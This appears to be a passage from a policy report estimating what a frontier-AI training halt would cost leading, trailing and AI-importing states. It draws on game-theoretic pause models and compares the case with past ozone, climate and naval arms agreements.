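If both states would have improved fourfold, an agreement to stop weakens neither relative to the other, though both forgo the improvement. If the leader would have extended its lead, it gives up that chance, and the trailing state benefits.

Pimpale thinks this is why a leader would refuse to sign. That is plausible for a government sure of winning. Suppose instead that one side is bound to gain a decisive advantage, that the leader has a 60% chance of being the one, and that being dominated is twice as bad as dominating is good. Then racing is worth

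0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2

and the leader would do better if both stopped. With that preference, it should race only if its chance of winning is above two-thirds. A lead of three to seven months hardly justifies such confidence, especially if rivals are prepared to use sabotage.

An agreement that preserved both states' confidence in their second-strike capability could also make each safer without making the other less secure. A state that fears losing this capability may build more warheads, scatter its launchers or let junior officers order a launch, and each step makes an accident more likely. Horowitz (2026) argues that states with more confidence in their second strike are less likely to use AI in ways that could make a crisis escalate at machine speed.

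The parties would still forgo better defences against states and armed groups outside the agreement. AI might, for example, help a missile shield stop a small North Korean attack, even if the shield could never stop a Russian one. But outsiders learn a good deal from the leading developers, so they would have less to copy if those developers stopped.

States would also still face the risk of a secret breach. A cheating state could hardly hide ten thousand interceptors, but it might hide a better model for analysing intelligence or breaking into networks. How much of an advantage it could gain would depend on its starting point and how soon the other states found out.

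### Small chances and very large stakes

A government might accept most of the objections above and still give the danger great weight. Let each of the four steps have the same probability, given that the steps before it have succeeded. Multiplying them gives the chance of a decisive advantage. To put a price on that chance, take Jones's estimate that avoiding one percentage point of extinction risk is worth $34 trillion to Americans, and suppose that officials consider domination by a rival a tenth as bad as extinction. Each percentage point is then worth $3.4 trillion:

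| Probability of each step | Chance that all four succeed | Value of avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.16% | $0.5 trillion |
| 30% | 0.8% | $2.8 trillion |
| 50% | 6% | $21 trillion |
| 70% | 24% | $82 trillion |

In the worked example for 2030, the middle estimate of the economic loss from a halt was $1.4 trillion a year. A less than 1% chance of domination would be worth twice that amount, although the economic loss would recur every year. Nobody has measured any of the four probabilities, and raising all four from 20% to 50% makes their product almost 40 times larger. Two ministers who disagree moderately about each step could therefore reach very different conclusions about a treaty.

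A state deciding whether to stop alone should count this sum as a cost, because its rival would continue and might gain the advantage. If both states stop and comply, neither can dominate the other, so the same sum counts as a benefit of the agreement. The leader also loses its own chance of dominance, which a confident government might value highly.

Governments should weigh other unlikely disasters in the same way. CNAS lists large-scale loss of control over AI as one way AGI could change the balance of power. A frightened rival might also start a war to prevent a decisive advantage that would never have materialised. If a 1% chance of foreign domination is enough to make a government race, a 1% increase in either of these risks should count heavily against racing.

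## How the cost differs between leading and trailing states

Even if an agreement bound every country equally, some would give up more than others. The leading state would give up whatever benefits its lead would have brought. A trailing state would also forgo better AI, but it might be glad to see the leader stop. Most countries have no frontier developer, so they would forgo the better models that foreign companies would have sold them. Cross-country estimates suggest that the United States would lose the largest share of its output, though not by a wide margin. How much of its lead it kept would depend mainly on where the agreement set the limit and how quickly a rival could catch up.

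### Which economies gain most from using AI

*Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) applies the task-based method to seven rich countries. It estimates that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain over the next decade, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan. After ten years, the top of each range would raise output per hour by about 14% in the United States and Britain and 8% in Italy and Japan.

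Much of the difference comes from the kind of work people do. Finance, professional services, publishing, telecoms and computer services make up about a quarter of the American economy and 23% of the British one, but only about 15% of the Italian, Japanese and German economies. AI can help with 50–80% of the tasks in such industries, compared with 10–30% in farming, mining and construction.

Differences in adoption widen the gap between countries. In these projections, 30–60% of firms in the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany use AI in their core business by 2034, against 15–50% in France, Italy and Japan. The British and Japanese figures are the least reliable because neither country had comparable data, so the economists inferred current adoption from skills, internet infrastructure and the mix of industries. Britain's expected gain is about the same as that of the United States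 even though it trains far fewer large models, so a country can gain a lot from AI that other countries develop.

*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), an International Monetary Fund study, covers the whole world. It scales each region's productivity gain by how many of its jobs AI could affect, how well prepared its institutions and workers are, and whether it can get the technology, then runs the results through a model of the world economy that includes investment and trade. For the United States, the productivity gain in its low case is about double Acemoglu's estimate, and the gain in its high case is more than a third below Aghion and Bunel's.

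| Region | GDP gain after ten years, low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Other advanced economies | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Emerging economies in Asia, with Russia | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.9% | 2.7% |

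China is well prepared for AI, scoring 0.64 on an index where the United States scores 0.77. But a larger share of its workers are in factories. Even in services sold mainly at home, 43% of Chinese jobs are highly exposed to AI, compared with 67% of American jobs. Cerutti and colleagues acknowledge that counting jobs may understate China's gain, since AI could also improve its robots and machines.

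The 5.4% rise in American output may overstate the gain, because the rise is smaller when measured in foreign goods. Much of the increase comes in services such as health care and education, which Americans mostly sell to one another. Those services get cheaper, and in the model the dollar falls in real terms.

Gains can differ more within Europe than between the United States and China. Cunningham quotes an IMF estimate that Luxembourg could gain 2% over five years, more than four times as much as Romania. Another study he summarises estimates ten-year gains from 1.5% in Ireland to 3.3% in Belgium. Even if the European Union negotiated as one party, its members would forgo different amounts.

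Studies with other methods and wider samples find a similar pattern. Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues compared 16 industries in 56 economies for the Bank for International Settlements and concluded that advanced economies will probably gain more from AI in the short run (*Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*). The OECD paper *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025) adds that poor internet connections, low education and scarce finance hold back adoption in poorer countries. The World Bank (2026) thinks that, on optimistic assumptions, AI could help make the 2030s the strongest decade for world growth since the 1970s, but it expects the benefits to vary between countries.

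Growth so far is weak evidence of who is right. In July 2026 the IMF forecast that the American economy would grow 2.3% that year, as technology investment made up for geopolitical troubles, according to Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026). But the United States also exports energy, which protected it from the rise in oil prices during the Iran war.

None of these studies simulates restraint. As with the other task-based estimates, each region would lose only part of the gain in the table under a compute cap. The studies also leave out most of the profit from selling AI. When a Brazilian bank rents an American model, Brazil's estimate includes the higher productivity, but the fee goes to the United States. A halt to training would prevent the sale of better models abroad, so these estimates probably understate the leading state's loss relative to other states' losses.

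### The American lead over China

In January 2026 the White House published the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*. The title refers to the Industrial Revolution, when the countries that industrialised pulled away from the rest, and the Council considers whether AI will cause a second such split. It ranks the United States first on most measures of AI, China second and the European Union third.

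The United States has a large lead over China in private investment and chips. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9 billion for Chinese companies. As of May 2025, the United States had about 74% of the world's AI computing capacity, although that estimate comes from a sample covering only 10–20% of the total. Almost all Chinese models had been trained on American hardware. The private investment figures exaggerate the gap because the Chinese state also spends heavily on AI. The Council of Economic Advisers cites an estimate of $56 billion for 2025. Including that spending would cut the American advantage from about twelvefold to less than twofold, though this comparison mixes different years and omits American public spending.

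The lead in the models themselves is short. By the estimates mentioned earlier, the best open Chinese models were three to seven months behind the best American ones in mid-2026. Microsoft found that only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200, and that the one furthest behind, Israel, trailed the United States by 11 months.

A country that spends far less and stays only a few months behind is probably learning a good deal from the leader. This flow of technical knowledge from a leading AI developer to a trailing one, called diffusion, happens through channels such as published research and released models, and it makes a lead in models hard to keep. A lead in computing is more durable. A freeze on training would not remove it, so American companies could still run existing models on a larger scale than their Chinese rivals.

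The Council lists forecasts of AI's effect on GDP that range from 1% to more than 45%, but it does not estimate how much each country could gain. It also excludes AI that could do everything people can. It suggests that growth from AI may matter especially to China and Europe, where growth has been slowing. The European Union's share of world output fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025. A government in that position might value a 4% gain in GDP more than the U.S. government values a 5% gain.

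### What governments say they would lose

American officials usually say that slowing down would mean losing a race. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by saying the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in 2026 that the real threat to AI safety would be letting any other nation set the global standard.

These statements don't quantify the loss. The closest estimate in the Council's report is for deregulation of the whole economy, which the Council expects to add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points a year to growth for two decades. The Council also argues that AI investment in early 2025 was so large that it seems to rule out the lowest forecasts of AI's effect. But those forecasts are about productivity, which spending on data centres doesn't measure.

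*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes how companies helped create this story through a decade of lobbying. In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started a huge project to build AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In its comments to the government on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every request, including looser copyright rules. Opponents of a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead.

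The article has its own point of view. Its author co-wrote the research behind it, and Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic and also funded groups that influenced President Biden's AI policy. Companies that profit from a claim may still believe it, or be right. But companies have used the rivalry with China to justify opposite policies. Anthropic wants tight controls on chip exports to keep China from building powerful AI first, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. An argument that supports whatever each company already wanted gives a government little evidence of how much it would lose by falling behind.

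The sacrifices governments accept are better evidence of what they believe than their rhetoric is. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips, giving up sales for American companies to slow China. Some of its officials thought that whoever reached AGI first would dominate for good. Under President Trump, the AI adviser David Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, and he preferred Chinese AI on American chips to Chinese AI on Chinese ones. That policy suits a government that regards AI mainly as a market, but it would be reckless for one that feared permanent domination by China. Although both administrations spoke of a race, the Biden administration would perhaps have lost the country's security by slowing down, while the Trump administration would mostly have lost sales and influence.

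Chinese plans describe AI more the way Washington used to describe the internet. The AI+ Initiative, the fullest statement of China's national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, help the economy and deal with an ageing population. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will explore ways of developing general AI. Transformer also reports that China is making no concerted effort to centralize its computing power, as a state project to build AGI would require.

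If those plans reflect what Chinese leaders want, they would give up relatively little under a cap on frontier training, because most of the value they seek comes from adoption. But the plans may understate China's interest in frontier AI, since a trailing state has reason to play down a race it might lose, just as American companies have reason to play it up. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want to build AGI. China's emphasis on cheap, practical AI may also partly reflect a shortage of advanced chips, and its leaders might want something else if they had more of them.

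The European Union agreed to buy $40 billion of American AI chips as part of a trade deal. The agreement suggests that the EU doesn't want to fall behind, but it was also a concession in tariff negotiations, so it doesn't show how much the chips are worth to Europe.

### Countries that buy their AI abroad

For a country with no frontier developer, the cost depends heavily on whether everyone stops or only that country loses access. Cerutti and colleagues simulated the second case by assuming that export restrictions and shortages would halve the productivity gains of low-income countries and of emerging economies other than China. The American gain is then more than three times that of low-income countries, instead of twice. If the American figure stays near 5.4%, low-income countries gain less than 1.8% instead of 2.7%.

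Under a universal halt, a trailing state would keep the models it already has, and nobody else would get better ones. It would forgo part of its gain from AI but would not fall further behind. The loss would also vary with how much AI a country's people use. Middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024 and low-income countries for less than 1%, according to the Council of Economic Advisers.

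A halt might also make these countries less dependent on foreign AI companies and governments. A government that rents foreign models for its hospitals and tax offices has to accept a foreign company's prices, and another state's export rules can cut it off. If the best models stopped improving, free models would come closer to them, and the country could run its own copies. Plan A would also help by making AI research public, though the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would ban the training that a new national developer would need.

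Some poor countries might be better off if the leading states stopped. The IMF study summarises work by Alonso and colleagues in which new robots and automation can lower GDP in developing countries, particularly if machines replace unskilled workers. The same assumption produces the highest American gain in that research, 19.5%. A cap would prevent only the harm to developing countries that came from new frontier models, and cheap robots might spread without those models.

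### How long a halted leader stays ahead

A leading state's biggest worry about stopping is that its rival won't. Catch-up time is how long a trailing state would need to reach a leader that has stopped, and it can be much longer than the lead itself. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that learns in two ways:

follower's progress = own research + fixed share of the remaining gap, gained through diffusion

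The further a trailing state's knowledge is behind the leader's, the more there is for it to copy. As the gap closes, less is left to copy, and the trailing state has to rely on its own research.

In a simplified version with constant research speed, the follower catches up more slowly as the gap narrows. Suppose the gap is 100 points, and each month the follower's own research adds 3.4 points and diffusion closes 13% of the remaining gap. The follower first gains about 16 points a month, a rate that would close the gap in about six months. Its gain falls to 10 points a month when the gap is 50 points and to little more than 3 as it draws level, so catching up takes 12 months.

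In the full version, where both sides' research speeds up, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody measured that share; Gan calculated it by finding how much diffusion would make a six-month lead consistent with a 12-month catch-up time, both figures taken from the AI Futures Project. In the simplified version, a four-month lead would imply a share of 94%, and an eight-month lead would imply 58%.

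China probably depends on diffusion less than this follower does. The follower's own research is equivalent to what a country could do with 1.7% of the leader's computing, whereas Chinese private investment alone was about 8% of American investment in 2024. Investment is a crude guide to computing, but a follower with roughly 7% of the leader's computing would catch up in about nine months, and one with as much computing as the leader would take 4.4 months. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company might catch up with a paused United States in about six months. That estimate fits a follower that keeps pace entirely through its own work.

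A leader that only slows down is in a better position. In the main example, it stays ahead if it devotes just under 1% of its computing to building better models, instead of the 50% it uses at full speed. But its lead shrinks almost to nothing, and any mistake about the rival's speed could put it behind. That is a risk for Amodei's proposal to pace American companies before China agrees to anything.

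Governments can also lengthen the catch-up time. Halving the rate of diffusion, for instance through better security at AI companies, adds 2.9 months. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as chip controls might do, adds 1.5 months.

### What both sides gain from pausing together

The same model estimates the probability of a catastrophe. It starts from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a single country developing AI at full speed faces a 75% chance. With two countries racing, the probability is 80%. It falls to 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and works on safety, and to 27% if both pause.

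The rival's cooperation therefore hardly reduces the danger in the first year, but it allows the pause to continue after that. A leader that pauses alone loses its lead after 12 months. If both countries pause, they can wait 24 months and cut the risk to 7%, or 36 months and cut it to 2.3%. These figures assume the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country safely finishes. If the other country's development stays dangerous afterwards, the chance of catastrophe with a 24-month pause is 79%.

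To see whether both governments would keep such an agreement, Gan gives each outcome a payoff. Survival is worth 1 to each country and sole control of the most powerful AI is worth another 4, which the two share equally if neither gets ahead. The chance of catastrophe reduces these values, pausing costs 0.2 and racing costs 0.8. If both pause and the remaining risk is 10%, each country gets

(1 − 0.1) × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

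| What a country does | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Each country gets a higher payoff by advancing, whatever its rival does, so without inspections both race and end up with 1.0 each, though both would prefer 2.5. These payoffs are assumptions chosen to illustrate the problem, not estimates of what the United States or China would gain. Gan states that there is no evidence to guide the values for survival and control.

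### Why the agreement has a time limit

Inspections can remove the temptation to cheat. A country that advances in secret gets 3.2 if its rival finds out too late and 1.0 if the rival finds out in time and starts racing again. With a 32% chance of discovery in time, cheating pays no more than complying:

0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

"In time" means before the cheating country has caught up. If cheating begins at the start of the pause, inspectors have 12 months to find it. But chips keep accumulating during the pause, with computing doubling every six months in the example, so a secret programme that begins later runs faster. The gap in AI capability stays the same, but the leader has less time to react and inspectors have to work harder to find a breach.

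| Months into the pause | Months to answer a breach | Payoff after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, the payoff from cooperating drops below the 1.0 that each country would get from racing, and neither would still be willing to pay for inspections. If inspections cost half as much, cooperation would last until month 31.8. If they cost twice as much, it could not begin. Cooperation would end in month 10.9 with a two-month delay in responding to a breach, and in month 25.5 with a shared commitment to safety research. If the agreement also stopped the growth of computing, the time to respond would stay at 12 months and this limit on how long cooperation lasts would disappear.

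The example sets the cost of pausing at only 0.2, which has to cover everything a country loses by waiting, including the forgone economic value estimated above. If this cost were 0.3 for both countries and nothing else changed, cooperation would end between months 11 and 12. If it were above roughly 0.44, the two would never reach an agreement. An extra loss of about a tenth of the 2.5 payoff from cooperation is therefore enough to prevent an agreement, and governments that believed the higher growth forecasts could easily expect to lose that much.

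The model's figure of month 18.9 also depends on how dangerous governments think a race would be. If they believe the risk of catastrophe is 80%, the leader would rather let its rival cheat than start racing again, so its threat to respond isn't credible until safety research has made a race less deadly. Cooperation then works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If they think developing AI at full speed carries a 25% risk, they gain too little from pausing and the agreement fails almost immediately.

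Even when it works, inspection deters cheating only by making it unprofitable on average. About two in three breaches would still succeed, which a cautious government might find unacceptable. Gan also counts only the money spent on inspections, not the risk that inspectors learn military secrets.

### When second place is worth nothing

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, explains why two countries might race even if each expected the race to end badly. The winner takes everything, and an AI disaster harms both countries equally, whichever of them causes it. A government then compares

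racing: chance of winning × prize − shared disaster

waiting: nothing − shared disaster

The disaster appears in both lines and cancels out, so it gives neither country a reason to wait. Smaller accidents during the race would not stop it either. Waiting becomes attractive only if coming second is worth something, or if a country that causes a disaster bears more of the harm itself.

The argument holds under those assumptions, but both are doubtful. If one country's restraint makes a disaster less likely, the two terms no longer cancel. Gan, for example, assumes a 40% risk of disaster when both countries advance and 20% when only one does. Second place also has considerable economic value. The IMF estimates that China gains about two-thirds as much from AI as the United States does, relative to the size of their economies. Tan's assumption is plausible only if the winner gains a decisive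 advantage, so the model describes what governments would do if they believed they faced such a race.

Governments would also have to act without knowing exactly how far along their rivals were. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) study how this uncertainty affects the risks countries take, and how that effect depends on how decisive the race is. Uncertainty would also complicate a pause. A leader might believe that its rival needs 12 months to catch up when the rival has as much computing as the leader and needs only 4.4 months. By Gan's formula, the leader would then need about 2.7 times as many inspections as it had planned.

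### Whether a freeze favours the leader

Whether a freeze favors the leading state depends on the kind of limit. If each country has to stop where it is, a lead of a few months becomes permanent, at least in principle, and the follower loses its chance to catch up. If the agreement sets a common ceiling above the leader's current level, roughly as Plan A does, the follower reaches it a few months after the leader and the lead disappears. A ceiling below existing models, as in the treaty of Scher and colleagues, keeps both countries from training replacements, but the state with more chips keeps an advantage in running the models that remain.

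A constant lead in capability can become less useful over time. In Gan's example, the gap stays the same, but the time the follower needs to catch up falls by more than half in two years. A leader that treated its frozen lead as a safety margin would overestimate that margin.

An unequal agreement is also harder to keep. If the leader would get 60% of the control in a contested race, instead of half, the follower has less to gain from cooperating and more reason to cheat. Cooperation then lasts only until month 2.9, compared with month 25.7 if the leader's share is 45%. A leading state may therefore have to give up some of its advantage, perhaps by sharing access to AI or its profits, to keep the other side complying.

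The leader might instead lose more because it had more to gain. The IMF's figures support this only modestly. Suppose, generously, that half of each country's gain in the high case depended on new training. A halt would then cost the United States 2.7% of GDP after ten years and China about 1.8%. The American economy would gain about 1.8% relative to the Chinese one without the halt and 0.9% with it. The United States would therefore lose about 0.9% relative to China, a third of its absolute loss, and ordinary differences in growth between the two countries could outweigh that within a year.

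Very fast growth would change that. In Astral Codex Ten's example, American output grows to nine times Chinese output in ten years. A halt over that period would deprive the United States of that whole advantage and spare China the danger it posed. Restraint is therefore most valuable to the follower under the same forecast in which the leader gives up the most, provided the follower expects to stay behind. If diffusion kept the two countries a few months apart, as it has so far, a joint halt would cost both a great deal of income and leave the balance between them much as it was.

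## Forecast and actual costs of ozone, climate and arms agreements

Nobody has yet paid for a pause in frontier AI, but governments have signed other agreements that raised costs for their industries or took weapons away from their armed forces. Officials and companies usually forecast the damage, and researchers later checked some of those forecasts. Most of the treaties that governments accepted cost little. The United States agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer at an estimated cost of 0.03% of GDP a year, and refused a climate treaty that one forecast put at about 3%. The worked example of an AI halt gave losses of 0.4–26% in 2030.

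### Phasing out CFCs

Manufacturers used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists suggested that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 froze CFC use in rich countries from 1989, then cut it by 20% from 1993 and by half from 1998.

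In *Ozone Background Paper*, a memo from the White House Council of Economic Advisers, Moore (1987) reported an industry estimate that a freeze on CFCs would cost the United States about $1 billion up to 2000. Moore thought a freeze followed by a 20% cut would cost at most $13 billion, and that the lives saved would be worth about 100 times as much. In December 1987 an industry alliance predicted that new rules would double the price of CFCs and cost the industry $5.5 billion by 2010, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*.

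The most detailed forecast was the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988). It puts the American cost of controls like those in the treaty at $21 billion up to 2075, with future costs discounted. That is equivalent to a constant cost of about $500 million a year, or 0.01% of American GDP in 1985. For each use of CFCs, engineers estimated the cost of switching to another chemical, recycling the CFCs or giving up the product. They were least sure how quickly firms would switch. Depending on that speed, a freeze alone might cost $7 billion or $19 billion, and an eventual 80% cut $24 billion or $65 billion.

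EPA didn't count the $1.9–7.3 billion that customers might pay CFC makers through higher prices up to 2000, because that money would only move from one group of Americans to another.

Governments soon went beyond the original treaty and agreed to phase out CFCs altogether. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) estimates that a complete phase-out would cost the United States $2.0 billion a year and the world $6.3 billion, about 0.03% of GDP in both cases. *The High Cost Of Cool*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, forecast a much higher cost of $44.5–99.4 billion over ten years for American refrigeration and air conditioning alone. Even the top of that range is about 0.14% of GDP a year.

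There is no complete account of what the phase-out finally cost. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) says that new technology brought the American cost below $21 billion. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) found that a 1986 forecast was too high, one of EPA's two 1988 scenarios was about right, and the other was too low. One reason the last estimate was too low is that governments brought the phase-out forward, before some of the cheaper substitutes were ready.

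Companies had spent the two years between those forecasts looking for alternatives. In 1986 nobody could make HFC-134a, a coolant that does not harm ozone, commercially, but from 1991 most new American car air conditioners used it.

### Why the United States backed Montreal and refused Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gases for rich countries, which together were to emit about 5% less in 2008–12 than in 1990. The American target was a 7% cut. China, India and other developing countries had no targets.

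Forecasts of the American cost differed by a factor of 25 to 39. In an early analysis, the Clinton administration estimated that the average family's energy bill would rise by $70–110 a year. An industry-funded study put the cost at $2,700 per household and $300 billion in lost GDP. With roughly 100 million households and GDP of $9 trillion, the first forecast comes to about 0.1% of GDP and the second to 3.3%. Sunstein considers the industry figures wildly inflated, but they were widely publicized.

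The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer made a more careful estimate of $325 billion in total, in 1990 dollars. They assumed that rich countries could trade emission permits with each other, so a country where cuts were expensive could pay for cuts elsewhere. Their estimate was $852 billion without trading and $91 billion with worldwide trading.

Sunstein draws on the work of Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, to argue that the United States judged both agreements mainly by what they would do for Americans:

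| | Montreal (1985 dollars) | Kyoto (1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the United States | $21 billion | $325 billion |
| Benefit to the United States if all parties comply | $3,575 billion | $12 billion |
| Benefit if the United States acts alone | $1,373 billion | About zero |

He claims only that senators had a rough idea of the balance, not that they studied these figures. Party politics doesn't explain the two decisions well. The Senate unanimously approved the Montreal Protocol under Ronald Reagan, a Republican. In 1997, under Bill Clinton, a Democrat, it voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or leave developing countries without commitments.

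A large error in the cost forecasts would probably not have changed the decision on either CFCs or Kyoto. The think tank's highest cost estimate for CFCs, $99.4 billion, is under 3% of the expected benefit. For Kyoto, even the $91 billion estimate is more than seven times the benefit. Nordhaus and Boyer expected the treaty to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, largely because it left out the countries whose emissions were growing fastest.

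The two columns are not perfectly comparable because the results depend on the rate used to discount future benefits. EPA used only 2% a year. At 6%, the avoided cancer deaths were still worth about 12 times the cost of the ozone treaty. Sunstein accepts that a lower rate would greatly increase the estimated benefits of cutting greenhouse gases.

A government that accepted Charles Jones's valuation of extinction risk would conclude that a one-year AI pause that cut this risk by one percentage point would be worth far more than it cost, as the Montreal Protocol was. But EPA could calculate how many skin cancers the protocol would prevent using the measured effects of ultraviolet light, and nobody has comparable evidence of how much a pause would reduce the risk from AI.

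Barrett puts more weight than Sunstein does on enforcement and on leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to countries outside the agreement. Unlike Kyoto, the Montreal Protocol included trade sanctions against countries that did not comply. It also gave developing countries a ten-year grace period and a fund that started at $400 million. An AI agreement would face leakage too if developers could move their training runs to a country that had not signed.

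Kyoto's costs were also very uneven. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that, with permit trading among rich countries, the treaty would cost the world a net $217 billion, less than it would cost the United States alone. Russia and eastern Europe would have gained $112 billion from selling permits they didn't need, since their emissions had collapsed along with their economies. Orszag and Dinan (2008), in a reply to Sunstein, agree that trading would reduce the total cost but doubt it would do much to change which countries benefit from a treaty. Payments between states could offset the uneven costs, and an AI agreement might also need them if it cost the leading state most.

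American CFC makers had a commercial reason to accept the ozone treaty, because they were well placed to sell the substitutes and an international agreement would stop foreign rivals from undercutting them with the old chemicals. Magraw (2008) objects that greenhouse gases come from a much wider range of activities than CFCs and require deeper changes. A handful of companies train frontier AI models, much as a handful made CFCs, but AI could spread into nearly as many activities as fossil fuels.

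Since the United States never joined Kyoto, nobody can check the $325 billion forecast. The 15 countries that shared a European target met it together, with help from the recession that began in 2008, although Sunstein had expected most European Union members to miss their targets. By the end of 2012, a credit for a tonne of carbon dioxide cost less than a euro. That price is a poor guide to what the United States would have paid, because the United States was the largest potential buyer and had stayed out of the market.

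### What deeper climate cuts would cost

The Stern Review, a 2006 report to the British government by the economist Nicholas Stern, gave the best-known estimate for a much deeper cut in emissions. Stern expected it to cost about 1% of world GDP a year by 2050, with a range from a 1% gain to a 3.5% loss. He compared this with damage of 5–20% of GDP from unchecked warming. In 2008 he doubled the cost to 2% because he now thought emissions needed to fall further.

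The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, published its latest estimates in 2022. It projected that if countries acted together to limit warming to 2°C, world GDP in 2050 would be 1.3–2.7% lower than without emissions cuts. For 1.5°C, the loss would be 2.6–4.2%. Like the estimates of forgone value, these figures exclude the damage that restraint would prevent.

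The IPCC also expects the world economy to at least double between 2020 and 2050 with those cuts. Doubling in 30 years takes growth of 2.3% a year, so a loss of 1.3–2.7% means people reach a given income about 7 to 14 months later.

### Whether forecasts of regulatory costs run high

The ozone case has encouraged a belief that rules usually turn out cheaper than governments expect. Harrington and colleagues tested it on 25 environmental, workplace safety and traffic rules, mostly American. They compared the agencies' forecasts with later assessments and generally called a forecast accurate if it was within 25% of the outcome:

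| | Forecast too high | Accurate | Forecast too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Cost per unit of pollution cut | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Amount of pollution cut | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

Some of the errors were large. A technical consultant to American regulators forecast that a rule to protect people from vinyl chloride, which is used to make plastic, would cost $1 billion. Industry spent about a quarter of that. Within a year of the rule, a company was selling a better process for making the plastic.

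In other cases the total was low because firms did less than the rule required. Three steel companies spent $5–7 million on protecting workers from coke-oven fumes instead of the forecast $91 million, largely because they didn't fully comply. Incomplete compliance also reduces the benefits. The two main federal agencies in the sample underestimated the cost per unit about as often as they overestimated it. The clear exceptions were rules that used permits or charges to let firms choose how to make the cuts. For those rules, the agencies overestimated the unit cost in seven cases out of eight.

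Harrington and colleagues also point to how agencies make forecasts. Officials sometimes calculate the highest plausible cost so that a rule will survive in court. They may soften the rule without updating the estimate. When a forecast is too low, the affected companies complain and officials correct it, but hardly anyone complains about one that is too high.

Several of these pressures would affect estimates for AI. Companies that expected to lose money would object to a low figure, and negotiators might weaken an agreement after economists had estimated its cost. Developers would also look for ways to get more from the models they could still use.

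But new technology would not help an AI agreement in the way it helped the ozone treaty. The refrigerant HFC-134a cools cars without destroying ozone. If a developer found a way to reach the next level of AI capability with a tenth of the computation, the economic loss would shrink, but the danger the treaty was meant to prevent would return. For this reason, the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues restricts algorithm research, and its cost would be harder to reduce through invention. The best candidates for a true substitute would be narrow systems, such as a medical model that helps to find drugs, if they could work without being dangerous in other ways.

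A more basic problem is that Harrington and colleagues studied only direct costs, such as new equipment and its upkeep. They left out discouraged investment and forgone innovation because these are very hard to measure for a single rule. Such losses would make up most of the cost of an AI halt, and we can infer very little about them from past overestimates of the price of equipment such as filters.

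Harrington and colleagues note, however, that defence programmes and first-of-a-kind private projects regularly cost more than planned. French engineers badly underestimated the cost of the Panama Canal in the 1880s because they relied on their experience at Suez. An inspection system for AI data centres would also be the first of its kind, so governments should probably expect it to run over budget.

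The pattern of overestimates is some reason to discount companies' claims about the direct cost of complying with an AI agreement, but not to reduce the estimates of forgone value, which could be far too high or far too low. The benefits may also differ from forecasts. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites later reviews of 22 rules, which found that regulators had overestimated the benefits of 10 by at least 25% and underestimated those of six.

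### Weapons that states agreed to give up

The value of a forgone weapon is harder to express in money, but the parties' behaviour shows roughly what they thought they were losing.

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships they could barely afford. At a conference in Washington in 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, offered to scrap 15 large warships that were still under construction. The United States had already spent more than $330 million on them, nearly 0.5% of its annual GDP. The treaty of 1922 stopped most battleship building for ten years and limited the American, British and Japanese fleets to a ratio of 5:5:3.

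Many Japanese admirals thought they needed a fleet 70% as large as the American one to defend their country, but the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty allowed them 60%. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted because the navy was taking about a third of the national budget and the United States could outbuild Japan in an open race. He saw the treaty as a way to keep Japan from falling further behind. Japan also obtained a ban on new American fortifications in much of the western Pacific. American code-breakers had read Japan's instructions to its delegates and knew that it would settle for 60%.

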